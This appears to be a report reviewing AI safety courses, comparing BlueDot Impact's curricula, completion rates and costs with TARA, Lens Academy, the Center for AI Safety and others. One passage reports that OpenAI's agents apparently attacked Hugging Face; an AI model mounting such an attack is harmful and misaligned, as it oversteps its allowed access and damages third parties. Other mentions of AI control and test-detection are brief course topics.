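| 2 | Drivers of AI Progress | Drivers of AI Progress |
| 3 | Pathways to Harm: power concentration, gradual disempowerment, pandemics, infrastructure collapse | Pathways to Harm: loss of control, authoritarianism, biological misuse |
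| 4 | Defence in Depth: prevent, constrain, withstand | Strategies for the AGI Transition: the technical challenge, pacing, alternatives, objections |
| 5 | Start Contributing | Start Contributing |

In April, the fourth unit took about two and a quarter hours and taught defence in depth as three layers instead of five. On preventing dangerous training, BlueDot Impact assigned an open letter calling for an international AI treaty and a chapter from Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*. The chapter predicts that the US government will take charge of building AGI. Compute governance, which was required reading in 2023, was now optional.

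BlueDot Impact used introductions to alignment and AI control to cover constraining dangerous capabilities, along with a text on preventing the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Safety evaluations, originally planned for the "detect" layer, were now optional reading for this topic.

BlueDot Impact listed only one required reading on withstanding dangerous actions, *d/acc: one year later*. Its author, the programmer Vitalik Buterin, wants to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves. Texts on how society could adapt to AI were optional.

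By September, BlueDot had replaced this unit. The new one has lessons on pacing (deliberately controlling how fast companies develop more capable AI) and on objections to the strategy. Participants then write their own assessment of the situation.

The new lesson in the first unit covers an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI reported in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried out the attack in July. An agent is an AI system that can take a series of actions by itself, such as running programs.

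BlueDot had added a major event to the course within about two months. It had also given loss of control its own lesson. In April, loss of control wasn't among the four threats that participants could choose to study in depth, although they may have met it earlier in the unit. BlueDot hasn't said whether the attack led to the new lesson, but it would be a natural reason.

Some parts of the course changed much more than others. The career unit was almost the same in both versions, and the unit on what drives AI progress kept its title and outline. But defence in depth, which BlueDot had announced in 2025 as the basis for all its courses, no longer had a unit in the course most people take first. Someone who finished AGI Strategy in April would have missed the attack and the new lesson on pacing, though BlueDot may have kept many of the old readings under new headings.

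Frequent changes may also lead a course to spend too much time on recent incidents, which can seem more important in the weeks after they happen than they will a year later.

### The current governance course

BlueDot Impact relaunched its *AI Governance* course in late 2025, with a length of less than 30 hours. The course was for policy professionals moving into AI, technologists moving into policy, and researchers who wanted to build a portfolio. It is now called *Frontier AI Governance*. In July 2026, BlueDot still described it as a 25-hour course to take after *AGI Strategy*.

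According to its current page, BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* course takes about 40 hours over six units. It requires no previous course, but participants need some familiarity with AI's capabilities and risks. The page mentions people who work in national security, economics, diplomacy or journalism and want to use what they learn in their existing jobs.

The outline in BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* starts with how to judge claims about AI. Participants look at system cards and at organisations that measure AI's abilities. They map who has power over AI development and which decisions depend on others in the second unit. The third compares policy proposals, and the fourth covers how governance could work if AI progress became much faster. The sixth is about finding a way to contribute.

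The fifth unit covers contested questions, including what to do about open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and who, if anyone, should slow down the development of the most advanced AI. Three other questions in this version of the outline were still marked as work in progress. One is about the prospects for international AI governance, a subject that had its own week in 2023.

### Do the courses inform people or persuade them?

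BlueDot thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and wants many more people to work on preventing one, so it has a reason to convince people of the danger.

An early course may have made people more worried. In the organisers' survey after the summer 2021 round, 42% of respondents said they had become more concerned about AI risk, 5% had become less concerned, and 49% reported no change. Some of those who had become more worried said they now understood more ways AI could cause harm. Those who had become less worried felt they understood the situation better and had noticed how much researchers disagreed.

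These figures don't show that the course was slanted, because a fair course about a serious danger could have the same effect. Only 83 people responded, and they had already chosen to spend weeks studying the subject.

BlueDot can point to several ways it encourages participants to make up their own minds. Participants in Frontier AI Governance have to defend and revise their views, and BlueDot Impact includes the exercises "Face off" and "Argue it out (with yourself)". In 2024, Drago told participants that BlueDot didn't endorse policy ideas and that prizes reflected only the quality of the work. The governance readings have included rival proposals since at least 2023, when participants read both OpenAI's charter and an essay about slowing AI down.

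The discussions can also introduce people to other opinions. In BlueDot Impact's *Alignment participant user interviews*, people from the June 2024 alignment round said they went to meetings partly to hear different perspectives. But this only works if cohort members disagree, and after the March round Jones thought participants had probably agreed too much in the voting exercises.

Most of the disagreement that BlueDot builds into its courses is about how to respond to the danger, with less attention to whether the danger is as serious as BlueDot believes. The experts it interviewed for the redesign came from the AI safety community, so even those who recommended opposite policies probably shared many assumptions about the problem. When BlueDot presented its five layers, it said the debate should be about how thick each one is, not whether they are needed. Someone who expects AI to improve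 slowly, or who thinks the layers would mostly protect today's leading companies, would dispute that they are needed.

BlueDot Impact's advertising for its AGI Strategy course is more one-sided than the course's exercises. It addresses people who already doubt that AI developers have a serious plan and who want to change that. It quotes four prominent people, including the heads of Anthropic and Google. One predicts that AI could surpass almost all humans at almost everything shortly after 2027, the other three warn about where AI could lead, and none of them says the fears are exaggerated.

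In the September version of the course, participants examine the objections and write their assessment at the end of unit four, then choose a focus and make a plan in unit five. On the five-day schedule, they have one night between the two units. Someone who found the objections convincing could still decide not to work on AI safety, but the last unit offers them little to do.

BlueDot does at least say openly that Frontier AI Governance concentrates on AGI and the most advanced AI, and isn't a course on AI ethics or corporate compliance. Participants can reasonably treat these courses as a good introduction to the debate among people who take catastrophic risk seriously, but they should also read critics outside the reading list to judge whether those people are right.

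The courses also cover some countries more than others. BlueDot Impact says its Frontier AI Governance course draws heavily on American examples, alongside material on Britain, the EU, China and international coordination. This is partly justified, because many of the leading AI companies are American and US policy affects everyone who uses their models. But a government with no leading AI company or chip industry can't copy most of what the US government might do. One Canadian group recommends BlueDot's governance course as preparation for its own, which covers Canadian policy and the role of middle powers.

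The participant from Nigeria who took AGI Strategy described a similar gap. They thought people discussing AGI strategy often assumed strong institutions, reliable infrastructure and coordinated government, which many countries don't have. For their project, they proposed a mobile laboratory to look for dangerous diseases in rural areas, where there is no wastewater system to monitor. They said the course had helped them narrow the idea, but that nobody in biosecurity had yet shown interest in it.

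## How do other providers' courses differ?

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, has run the course most like BlueDot's. Other providers have changed the format more. TARA, an Australian programme, teaches coding on Saturdays, while Lens Academy accepts anyone and gives students an AI tutor. Universities and public bodies also teach AI governance to working people, usually for different reasons.

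### A course with its own textbook

The Center for AI Safety ran its free online course from July to October 2024. According to the center's *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course*, participants would read for two to three hours a week and join a two-hour video discussion with an experienced facilitator. The first of the nine weekly meetings was an icebreaker, and the other eight covered the curriculum. Participants then had four weeks for a project, with a weekly check-in of one to two hours. The course took about five hours a week, or roughly 65 hours in total, though participants could spend as much time on the project as they liked.

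The main difference from BlueDot was the reading. BlueDot collects articles, papers and videos by many authors, but the Center taught from a textbook, which it published in print that December. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) treats AI safety as a problem for society as well as for machine learning, and draws on safety engineering, economics and the study of complex systems. It covers collective action problems, such as when every company might prefer that all of them slow down but none wants to slow down alone.

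The course also covered harms other than loss of control, including malicious use, accidents and enfeeblement, where people come to depend too much on AI. A textbook probably makes it easier for beginners to see how these topics fit together. But participants get most of the subject from one point of view, and a printed book is harder to update than a reading list.

Applicants didn't need technical knowledge. The organisers planned to group people by experience and considered an advanced track that would skip the first two weeks. Participants earned a certificate by attending the learning phase and submitting something from their project.

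The course had 240 participants, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024). There is no public figure for how many earned the certificate, and no sign of a later round with facilitators.

The Center had previously taught a more technical course, Intro to ML Safety, for people who already knew deep learning and wanted to do research. *Skill up in ML for AI safety* describes it as an eight-week course taking five hours a week, with recorded lectures, readings, homework and coding assignments. The 2024 course was also suitable for policymakers or economists.

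### TARA

Participants in the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) spend most of their time writing code. Gardner-Challis and Castaing helped to run the first round in Sydney and Melbourne from 1 March to 31 May 2025, and describe it in *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* (2025). They wanted to reach people who had outgrown introductory courses but couldn't leave their jobs or families for a full-time programme overseas.

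TARA used teaching material from ARENA, a full-time programme that lasts five weeks. Participants covered about one ARENA day per week, so the whole curriculum would have taken 25 weeks. The organisers chose parts of it instead:

- three weeks on the basics of machine learning
- five weeks on transformers (the design behind today's language models) and mechanistic interpretability
- three weeks on evaluations
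- three weeks on a project

They left out reinforcement learning, which several participants then asked for. It was on the list of topics for 2026.

Participants met in person on 14 Saturdays, from 9:30 a.m. to 5 p.m. Each session began with an hour-long lecture. Participants then programmed in pairs, with help from a remote teaching assistant. They changed partners every week to meet more people and see different ways of working. Some weren't fully engaged in their pairs, and some felt that differences in skill held them back.

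Before the project phase, participants studied for an average of 3 hours 25 minutes a week outside the sessions. Including the Saturday sessions, that makes nearly 11 hours a week, more than twice what BlueDot asks for. The Saturday sessions total 105 hours. Someone with a weekday job could take the course without taking leave, but would have only one full day off each week for three months.

#### Who got in, and who finished

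TARA accepted 21 of its 46 applicants (46%). The organisers chose them from written applications, without interviews or a coding test, and later said they would consider adding both. Participants included full-time software engineers, students and academic machine learning researchers. *Announcing TARA*, the advert for the next round, puts the share of full-time professionals at 45%.

Each participant paid a bond of AUD 150 and got AUD 165 back if they attended at least 10 of the 14 sessions and completed a project. By that standard, 19 of the 21 participants (90%) completed the programme.

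The bond may have helped, but TARA had no comparison group without one. Participants also saw the same people in person every week and had agreed from the start to give up 14 Saturdays. Any of these could explain the high completion rate. With only 21 people, two more dropouts would have lowered it to 81%.

All 19 participants who finished TARA answered the final survey. On average, they rated their likelihood of recommending it at 9.43 out of 10, and all of them were very or extremely satisfied with how the organisers ran it. They agreed less about its length: 37% thought 14 weeks was about right, 37% a little too long and 26% a little too short. Gardner-Challis and Castaing concluded that the length was good, and it may be the best compromise, although most participants would have preferred a shorter or longer course.

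Of the 19, 15 said they were more motivated to work in AI safety than before. One was less motivated, mainly because the material was difficult. Finding that out could still be useful for someone who had been thinking of leaving a job to do technical research.

The later advert makes some of these results look slightly better. It says 89% were more motivated, but 15 of 19 is 79%. It also says 94% would recommend the programme, which looks like the average score of 9.43 turned into a percentage of people.

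#### What participants did next

Projects included a test of whether models understand their own thinking, improvements to interpretability software, and research on removing knowledge of biological weapons from a language model. By the time Gardner-Challis and Castaing wrote their report, one participant had accepted a place on a research programme, and three others had found part-time AI safety roles through their projects.

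*Announcing TARA* reports that, after six months, 29% of those surveyed had won places on competitive fellowships and 29% had moved into AI safety roles. The advert doesn't give the number of people surveyed or the overlap between the two groups. Each 29% could be 4 of 14 people, 5 of 17, or 6 of all 21 participants.

Broeren (2026) reported in *Zac Broeren's Quick takes* that 9 of the 15 graduates TARA had tracked (60%) had secured a fellowship or an AI safety role within a year. If none of the four untracked graduates had done so, the rate would be 47%. Broeren completed the first round and now manages the technical programme, and it's unclear whether he is one of the nine.

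This is a good result for a part-time course, but the participants could already program and wanted to work in the field. Some of them would probably have found a fellowship or role without it.

#### Cost and growth

The 2025 round cost AUD 18,880, or AUD 899 for each person who started. Each additional student would have cost about AUD 382, until the group needed a second teaching assistant. These figures are low partly because the venues were free. The organisers were also either volunteers or paid from other grants, and Gardner-Challis and Castaing note that the cost would otherwise have been much higher.

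Teaching alone now costs a substantial part of that amount. For the second round of 2026, TARA advertised for teachers at AUD 80 an hour for about 13 hours a week, which comes to about AUD 14,560 over 14 weeks. If each teacher has about 26 participants, as TARA planned for the previous round, teaching costs about AUD 560 per person.

TARA is still free to participants and covers teaching, computing time and Saturday lunches. It has grown quickly. Before the March 2026 round, Kyriacos (2026) said in *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes* that TARA had accepted about 75 people across Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Manila, Tokyo and Singapore, and had room for nine more. *Technical Alignment Research Accelerator*, a listing for that round, describes the intended participants as strong Python programmers.

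For the second round of 2026, TARA considered 12 cities, including Bangalore, Delhi, Hong Kong and Auckland, and planned to choose among them based on the number and strength of applicants. No completion rate for either 2026 round seems to be public, so it isn't yet clear whether the 90% completion rate from TARA's first round will hold in larger groups.

### Lens Academy

Lens Academy is a free online provider that focuses on one danger, AI that is much more capable than people and has the wrong goals. It argued in its launch post, *Superintelligence risk education that scales*, that most courses touch on too many topics and that people finish them unable to explain why alignment is hard.

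Unlike BlueDot, Lens has no application process. Once it has enough students, it wants people to be able to start within days of signing up, at an additional cost of less than $10 per student. Software forms the groups, sends invitations, records attendance and lets students switch meetings. Volunteers called navigators lead the discussions. In early 2026, its first group of 20 students was close to finishing a seven-week trial.

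Lens Academy's introductory course, AI Risk Fundamentals, now takes six weeks. Most of the reading comes from one book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to a participant's account, *Reflections on Lens Academy*, students finish each chapter by writing down everything they can remember before looking back at the text. They then note what confused them and which claims they doubted, and finally answer questions that involve explaining or assessing an argument.

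An AI tutor comments on students' answers and explains difficult passages. It may sometimes be wrong, but students can catch its mistakes in weekly meetings. Each student also has an accountability partner who checks every week that they have done the reading, which one participant found surprisingly effective.

The participant had worried that a single book would feel restrictive but found that it improved the discussions because everyone was working from the same arguments, which is an advantage for beginners. However, the book argues for an extreme conclusion, and a student who reads little else may not know which of its claims other researchers dispute. Asking students what they doubt doesn't help those who know too little to question the book.

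Responding to the review, Lens's founder said the book wasn't perfect but made a relatively compelling introductory case, and expected to add other material, especially on the wider field and what students could do next. Lens's other courses already use dozens of separate texts. People can take one of these courses, an advanced course on forecasting AI progress and preventing an AI takeover, in six weeks or five days.

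Lens says it tries to measure whether students understand an idea, not just whether they have opened the reading. It has built AI-marked tests, including spoken role-plays. These could eventually produce better evidence of learning than BlueDot has published, but Lens does not appear to have published test results or completion rates so far. The participant's account is favourable, but they already thought AI safety was important and were moving into the field.

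### Local groups

Many people take BlueDot's material with a local group. Depending on where the group meets, this may be easier to fit around work than an online cohort, or much harder. BlueDot has counted at least 100 such groups. They choose their own participants and facilitators, so quality probably varies more than it does on BlueDot's own courses.

Some providers keep BlueDot's schedule exactly. *Course Intake Form* is an application form for one such group, which teaches AGI Strategy in person. The organisers ask for a CV or LinkedIn profile, what applicants have already read about AI safety, and what they think is most neglected or concerning about advanced AI. They expect the form to take 15 minutes.

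AISIG, a group in the Dutch city of Groningen, taught AI Safety Fundamentals to more than 40 students over two years. It announced in *Courses* that it would switch to the Center for AI Safety's course in 2024–25 because that course covered a wider range of risks. AISIG's participants ranged from undergraduates to PhD students, so this was more a student course than one for professionals.

Groups can also drop the fixed course. CAISH's *AI Safety & Strategy Fast Track* describes a programme in Cambridge that starts with one to three introductory workshops, after which participants choose from further workshops and lectures by professionals and academics. This suits someone who can spare an occasional evening but not the same one every week, although people who choose different sessions won't get to know one another as well as a cohort would.

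The organisers of one online fellowship have taught on a larger scale. Their advert, *Better Futures Fellowship*, lists 11 rounds of various AI safety courses, with 2,361 applicants, more than 1,000 participants and 173 trained facilitators in total. The average recommendation score was 8.97 out of 10. The advert doesn't give a completion rate, and people who dropped out may have been less likely to give a score.

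The fellowship has five weeks of discussion at about five hours a week, then a four-week project at five to ten hours a week. Groups have four to eight members. The readings are mostly research by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleagues on how to make the long-term future better, so the fellowship is more a possible next step after an introductory AI safety course than an introduction.

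### University and public courses

Universities and public bodies mostly teach people to use or manage AI responsibly in their current jobs. BlueDot, TARA and Lens mainly want to get more people working to prevent a catastrophe. Someone who only wants help complying with the EU AI Act might therefore be better off with a course on ethics or regulation.

UCLA Extension, the continuing education division of the University of California, Los Angeles, charges $1,050 or more for *AI Safety, Policy, and Ethics*, an online course lasting at least 11 weeks. Students learn to analyse AI products in terms of ethics, safety and policy. "Safety" here includes the effects of ordinary products on society and the environment, so the content may differ from that of courses with similar titles.

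UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, launched a free nine-hour course with LG AI Research in July 2026. The agency says in FE News' *UNESCO launches first free course on Coursera* that it wants to turn its recommendation on AI ethics, which 193 countries have endorsed, into practical skills. Learners apply ideas such as privacy, transparency and human autonomy to decisions about real systems. The course is for policymakers, technology leaders, researchers and students. UNESCO planned versions in 11 languages, so it may reach civil servants who can't take BlueDot's courses because they are in English.

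The University of Colorado Boulder's *AI Ethics and Society's Future* is another beginners' course, which takes two weeks at ten hours a week. Learners use history and case studies to examine how AI affects different parts of society. Like UNESCO's course, it has a flexible schedule, so someone with a job could spread the work over a month or more.

### Studying alone

The Center for AI Safety now offers a free introductory course on Coursera that people can take alone. It announced the course in *AISN #83*, the 13 October 2026 issue of its *AI Safety Newsletter*. The course is a shorter, updated version of the textbook. Its three modules cover what AI can do and why it is improving, the main risks, and possible approaches to governance.

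Google DeepMind's alignment team has made a much shorter course, *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team*. It offers 75 minutes of recorded talks and exercises, with slides and a workbook. The team explains why advanced AI might pursue goals its developers didn't intend, and how DeepMind plans to deal with this. The course is a convenient way to hear the company's case, though the company is describing its own safety plans.

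Someone studying alone can start the same day, without applying or waiting for a facilitator to be available. They can pause for a deadline at work, skip what they know and spend three evenings on a difficult section. If they fall behind, they don't disrupt a group's discussion. This flexibility is particularly useful for shift workers and people who travel, who may never have the same two hours free each week.

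They also lose the weekly meeting, which gives many people a reason to do the reading. At the end of TARA, participants put their chance of completing ARENA's curriculum alone at 42% on average, and nine of the 19 put it at 30% or less. The participants had just finished a programme they liked, so they may have underestimated their chances, and ARENA's programming exercises are much harder than a general introduction. Still, people who were able to do the work doubted that they would have kept going alone.

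The Lens participant, who had studied AI safety alone for some time, described a different problem. They had no structured way to check whether they had understood an argument, and nobody regularly challenged their assumptions. Quizzes and AI tutors can catch factual mistakes, but they are less likely to put a learner in touch with an experienced colleague who disagrees with the learner or knows of a job.

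This may not matter much to someone who only wants to know what the debate is about. A short self-paced course is easy to quit and can help them decide whether to apply for something longer.

The table compares the main alternatives. Where a provider gives weekly hours, the total assumes that participants attend everything and keep to the estimate.

| Course | Time | Format | Entry | Content | Published results |
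|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety, Ethics and Society, 2024 | about 65 hours over 13 weeks | online groups | application, free | textbook on AI's risks to society; project | 240 participants |
| TARA, 2025 | 105 hours on Saturdays, plus home study | in person with a remote teacher | 21 of 46 accepted; refundable bond | programming, interpretability, evaluations; project | 19 of 21 completed; 9 of 15 tracked had a fellowship or role within a year |
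| Lens Academy, AI Risk Fundamentals, 2026 | 6 weeks | AI tutor and online groups | open to anyone, free | one main book on AI takeover | none known |
| In-person AGI Strategy group, undated | 25 hours over 5 weeks | in person | application | BlueDot's curriculum | none known |
| Better Futures Fellowship, undated | 45–65 hours over 9 weeks | online groups | application, free | research on the long-term future; project | none for this course; 8.97 out of 10 across 11 earlier rounds of other courses |
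| UCLA Extension, undated | at least 11 weeks | online | from $1,050 | ethics, safety and policy of AI products | none known |
| UNESCO, 2026 | 9 hours | self-paced | open to anyone, free | AI ethics at work | none known |
| University of Colorado Boulder, undated | about 20 hours | self-paced | Coursera subscription | AI's effects on society | none known |
| Center for AI Safety on Coursera, 2026 | 3 modules | self-paced | open to anyone, free | AI progress, risks and governance | none known |
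| Google DeepMind, undated | 75 minutes | self-paced | open to anyone, free | alignment and DeepMind's approach to it | none known |

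## How many people finish, and what changes the rate?

In BlueDot's June 2024 alignment round, about two thirds of participants attended the last discussion of the learning phase, half submitted a project, and just over a quarter submitted one that judges rated high-quality. The completion rate therefore depends on what counts as finishing, which organisers have variously defined as attending most of the discussions, submitting a project, or earning a certificate.

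### Three tests of completion

Organisers have measured attendance in two ways. In 2021 they counted people who came to at least three quarters of the seven weekly discussions, which meant missing no more than one. In 2024 BlueDot reported how many people attended the final session of the learning phase, which includes people who skipped several earlier weeks but excludes anyone who missed only that session.

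Completing a project takes more work than attending, but some people do useful work without submitting one. Jones mentions a participant in national security who did an interesting-sounding project at work but couldn't share it. Others had medical problems or family emergencies, or were still working on their projects after the deadline. A couple of people, particularly those who already had senior jobs in the field, chose to spend their time on other AI safety work.

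According to Jones, participants in the March 2024 alignment round could earn a certificate either by attending almost all the learning-phase sessions, or by attending most of them and submitting a project of at least moderate quality. He doesn't say how many sessions count as "almost all" or "most". Someone who had missed a few weeks could submit a project and still not get a certificate if the project was weak.

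BlueDot decided on this rule late in the course, and most of the questions it received about certificates were about who qualified. Jones thought that announcing the rule earlier might have motivated people. For the April 2024 round of the governance course, AI Safety Fundamentals promised participants a certificate after they submitted a project. A participant who came to every discussion but had no time for a project could therefore have earned a certificate in alignment but apparently not in governance.

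BlueDot doesn't appear to have published how many certificates it awarded in any of these rounds, so only attendance and projects can be compared.

### The figures for each round

The table includes BlueDot's pandemics course because it was the only other course with confirmed attendance figures when Jones reviewed the March 2024 round.

| Round | Attendance in the learning phase | Attended last project session | Submitted a project |
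|---|---|---|---|
| AGI safety, summer 2021 | 71% came to at least 75% of discussions (about 120 of 168) | no figure | no figure |
| AI alignment, 2022 | not reliably recorded | no figure | no figure |
| AI alignment, February 2023 | 44% at the last session (estimate) | no figure | 17% |
| Pandemics, October 2023 | 62% at the last session | 35% | 25% |
| AI alignment, March 2024 | 71% at the last session (session 7) | 39% | 36% |
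| AI alignment, June 2024 | 67% at the last session (session 8) | no figure | 50% |

The completion rates for 2021 and March 2024 are both 71% only by coincidence, because they used different tests. The 2021 test was stricter in one way, since a participant who missed two discussions failed it even if they attended the last one. In March 2024, only about 30% of participants missed at most one session, but that figure includes the project phase, so they had more sessions to miss.

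BlueDot Impact says it did not know who attended each session in 2022. Facilitators were supposed to report attendance on a form after each session, but they usually didn't fill it in. Records were still incomplete in early 2023, and the 44% for that round is BlueDot's best estimate. If that estimate left out people whose attendance wasn't recorded, some of the apparent improvement by 2024 came from better counting.

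The March 2024 round also has two figures for attendance at the last learning session. Jones put it at 74% in his July review of the curriculum and at 71% in October, when he compared it with the June round. He doesn't explain the change. The table uses the later figure.

Between March and June, the share of participants who attended session 8, at the end of the learning phase, fell from 71% to 67%. The share who submitted a project rose from 36% to 50%, and the share who submitted a high-quality one rose from 15% to 28%.

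In March, there were therefore about half as many projects as people at the last learning session, and in June about three quarters as many. These aren't exact conversion rates, since someone could miss that session and still submit a project. But fewer people reached the project phase in June, so the improvement came during that phase.

The number of high-quality projects per 100 participants rose because a larger share of participants submitted projects and the judges rated a larger share of those projects as high-quality. The share rated high-quality rose from 42% in March to 56% in June, which may partly reflect the new judges BlueDot hired between the rounds. At the March rate, the 50 June submissions would have included 21 high-quality projects instead of 28.

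### When people leave

In March 2024, the largest drop in attendance came between the learning phase and the project phase. Attendance was 75% at session 6 and 74% at session 7, then fell to 54% at the first project session a week later. That was a drop of 20 percentage points, compared with 26 over the whole learning phase. By the last project session, attendance had fallen to 39%.

Some of these people probably had what they wanted. A policy adviser who took the course to understand the technical debate had little reason to spend another 20 hours on a project. Others kept participating outside the group sessions. According to Jones, several met their facilitator individually because they found this more useful than the group session, and some came to only a few project meetings because they wanted more time to work alone. Attendance at the last project session (39%) was only slightly higher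 than the submission rate (36%), which Jones expected late projects to raise by one to three percentage points.

Jones also gives an average drop-out rate of 17% for the March round but doesn't define it. The rate is well below the share of people who were missing by the end of the learning phase, so it probably leaves out many people who stopped coming without formally withdrawing.

### Who keeps coming

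People with jobs had the best attendance in March 2024. Jones compared the groups across the whole course, which had an icebreaker, seven learning sessions and four project sessions.

| Group | Average sessions attended | Average, excluding people who attended none | Average absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 7.6 | 8.5 | 1.8 |
| Undergraduates | 5.9 | 7.6 | 3.2 |
| High-school students | 4.5 | no figure | 3.4 |

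The two averages imply that about 11% of professionals and 22% of undergraduates never attended. But 93% of people who confirmed a place came to their first meeting, so the averages may also include people who accepted a place informally but never confirmed it. Among those who started, the gap between professionals and undergraduates was 0.9 sessions instead of 1.7, so roughly half the difference came from people who never attended.

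BlueDot's absence records make busy people look less reliable than they were. BlueDot recorded an absence whenever someone missed their scheduled session, even if they made it up with another cohort that week. A consultant who switched from a Tuesday session to a Thursday one because of a client could have an absence on record and still have done the whole course.

Jones suggests professionals attended well because their working hours are regular, while undergraduates have changing timetables and events. Professionals who sign up for an online course may also be more serious about it than the average undergraduate, and have more practice at keeping appointments. He says the pandemics course had similar problems with undergraduates. The high-school students did worst, although BlueDot had admitted only a few and tried to choose committed ones.

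People who attend regularly don't necessarily submit a project. Jones doesn't report how many professionals submitted one, and some in senior roles saw no need to.

Drop-out also varied with how people had heard of the course. It was 7% among people who came through a search engine, 9% among those who came through Rational Animations, and a third among those who came through LinkedIn adverts. BlueDot had been about equally selective with the Rational Animations and LinkedIn groups. All three groups were small, but the difference suggests that rejecting most applicants doesn't guarantee that the rest will stay.

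### Keeping cohorts together

BlueDot Impact ran the first project phase of its alignment course in February 2023 and later called it "totally unstructured and not helpful". Participants spent much of it on things like career planning, and only 17% submitted a project. BlueDot had restructured the project phase by the October 2023 pandemics course, in which 25% of participants submitted one.

For the March 2024 round, BlueDot published more details about the projects in advance and asked participants to come up with ideas for session 7. Jones thinks both changes helped. But BlueDot also put people into new cohorts for the project phase. It says it wanted to group people with similar projects so they could help each other with the subject.

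Reshuffling participants into new cohorts for their projects seems to have done more harm than good, and Jones called it a mistake. Some participants disliked the change, and one facilitator said the project cohorts were much less engaged and lost many more people than the original cohorts, whose members had bonded.

BlueDot kept cohorts together on its April 2024 governance course, and Jones's first look at the data suggested that more people continued into the project phase, though he gives no figures. BlueDot then kept cohorts together on the June alignment course, where the drop-off was much smaller than in March.

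Keeping cohorts together probably has the best evidence of anything BlueDot tried, because facilitators, participants and the results of two later courses all support it. The drawback is that some people in June got little useful feedback because the rest of their cohort was working in different areas, a problem BlueDot had hoped to avoid by reshuffling cohorts.

### Templates, examples and check-ins

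Stable cohorts weren't the only change in June. According to Jones, BlueDot also introduced:

- a template for the project proposal, to help people get started
- a template for the final write-up
- weekly goals, with check-ins on whether people had met them
- clearer requirements to give each other feedback
- examples of the best earlier projects

Each of these changes addresses a problem. Participants in March had repeatedly asked for examples, but BlueDot had none from the alignment course to show them. Many said the main benefit of the project meetings was having to set a goal and report back on it, so more explicit check-ins strengthened what they already valued.

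The judges' ratings went up along with the number of submissions. This suggests that the write-up template didn't raise submissions mainly by making it easier to hand in unfinished work, which should have lowered the average quality.

Jones doesn't claim to know which change caused the improvement, only that it wasn't BlueDot's experiment with giving feedback on projects. The participants may also have been different, because BlueDot had improved its application form and advertising between the two rounds. To separate the effects, BlueDot could have given the templates to half the cohorts in one round and compared how many projects each half submitted.

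The 50% rate might have been even higher if BlueDot had made the deadline clearer. Several participants and facilitators had trouble finding it, and BlueDot has since put it on the main course page. People also wanted more help with programming problems.

BlueDot ran online coworking events where people could work on their projects at the same time, but few signed up. It decided not to repeat them without changing the format or how it presented them.

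### Small grants

Jones reports that BlueDot approved 93% of applications for project grants in the March 2024 round and took an average of 7.2 hours to decide. The median request was £267. He expected the scheme to cost about £2,250 in total, including no more than £250 of staff time.

Most applicants said that without the money they would have dropped their project or done a much more limited one. Two of the funded projects won prizes. The scheme also helped one participant who never applied, by prompting them to work out the cost of running some AI models. They had assumed it would be thousands of pounds, but it was about £10, and they paid it themselves.

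This is reasonable evidence that the grants improved particular projects, but weaker evidence that they raised the completion rate, because people asking for money have an obvious reason to say they need it. About £2,000 also can't have funded many projects at a median grant of £200. And the grants didn't pay people for their time, which is usually what someone with a full-time job lacks.

BlueDot has since expanded the idea. Landes (2026) reported in April that its Rapid Grants programme had made 77grants worth more than $50,000 over the previous few months, averaging roughly $650 each. Most went to course participants and facilitators doing technical AI safety research, and BlueDot wanted to triple the amount. Because the programme also supports facilitators, it can't show directly whether small grants help participants finish a course.

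### Removing people and merging cohorts

BlueDot's automatic removal of people who missed two meetings in a row had no clear benefit. Jones found that absences fell by only 3% by the third project session. If the policy had worked, they should have fallen sharply, because the software had by then removed people who missed the first two sessions.

The test wasn't fair, because the bug removed people who should have stayed and may also have left in others who should have gone. Jones still thought a working version would help, because few of the people who were correctly removed complained. He later planned to track absences more carefully and be stricter with people who missed many sessions without a good reason.

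Removing someone can help only the other participants finish, by giving organisers a better idea of who will come and making it easier to keep cohorts at a good size. It could also make attendance look better if organisers left the removed people out of the total, so any figure from a course with this rule needs a clear denominator.

BlueDot Impact also describes a gentler approach in its undated *Policies*. The attendance policy asks participants to attend every week and to join another group if they can't make their own. Those who don't may get a written warning, but BlueDot says it removes people only in very rare cases and takes illness and emergencies into account.

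There is no good evidence on whether merging cohorts helps people finish. Breaking up the smallest ones in June 2024 frustrated some participants and facilitators. In one case, BlueDot gave a cohort little warning and no chance to continue as it was, which Jones thought was probably a mistake. He doesn't say whether people from the merged cohorts finished at a different rate from others.

Even with those figures, it would be hard to tell whether merging cohorts makes people leave, because BlueDot merges cohorts that are already losing people. A participant who leaves after a merger might do so because of the disruption, or because they had been losing interest for weeks.

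BlueDot doesn't seem to have tried a refundable deposit like the one TARA used in its first round.

### Does a shorter course help?

Jones partly blamed the lower attendance in June 2024 on the extra week. This is plausible, since people have another week in which they might travel for work or fall ill, but his figures from March suggest that the effect should have been small. Attendance fell by only one point between sessions 6 and 7, and at the time he used this to argue that having one session fewer than other courses made little difference. At that rate, one more week would account for about a quarter of the four-point fall between the rounds.

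BlueDot Impact's courses are now much shorter, which might have shown whether course length affects completion. BlueDot gives a certificate to everyone who completes AGI Strategy, but no completion rate appears to be available for it or for the current technical and governance courses.

Between April and November 2026, BlueDot Impact blogged about facilitation, expenses and its plans, but none of the titles suggests a review of a course round like those Jones wrote in 2024. BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) lists about a dozen posts that look like participants' projects, including one on whether the AI model DeepSeek-R1 detects when someone is testing it. Some people are evidently finishing projects, but the list doesn't show how many started, so it can't be used to calculate a completion rate.

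BlueDot Impact could also report better completion rates for both new courses even if people's behaviour hadn't changed, because technical projects now have their own course. In 2024, someone who did all the reading and then stopped counted as a participant who hadn't submitted a project. The same person can now complete Technical AI Safety and never apply for the project course, which requires coding experience and provides weekly mentoring from an expert.

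### Comparison with open online courses

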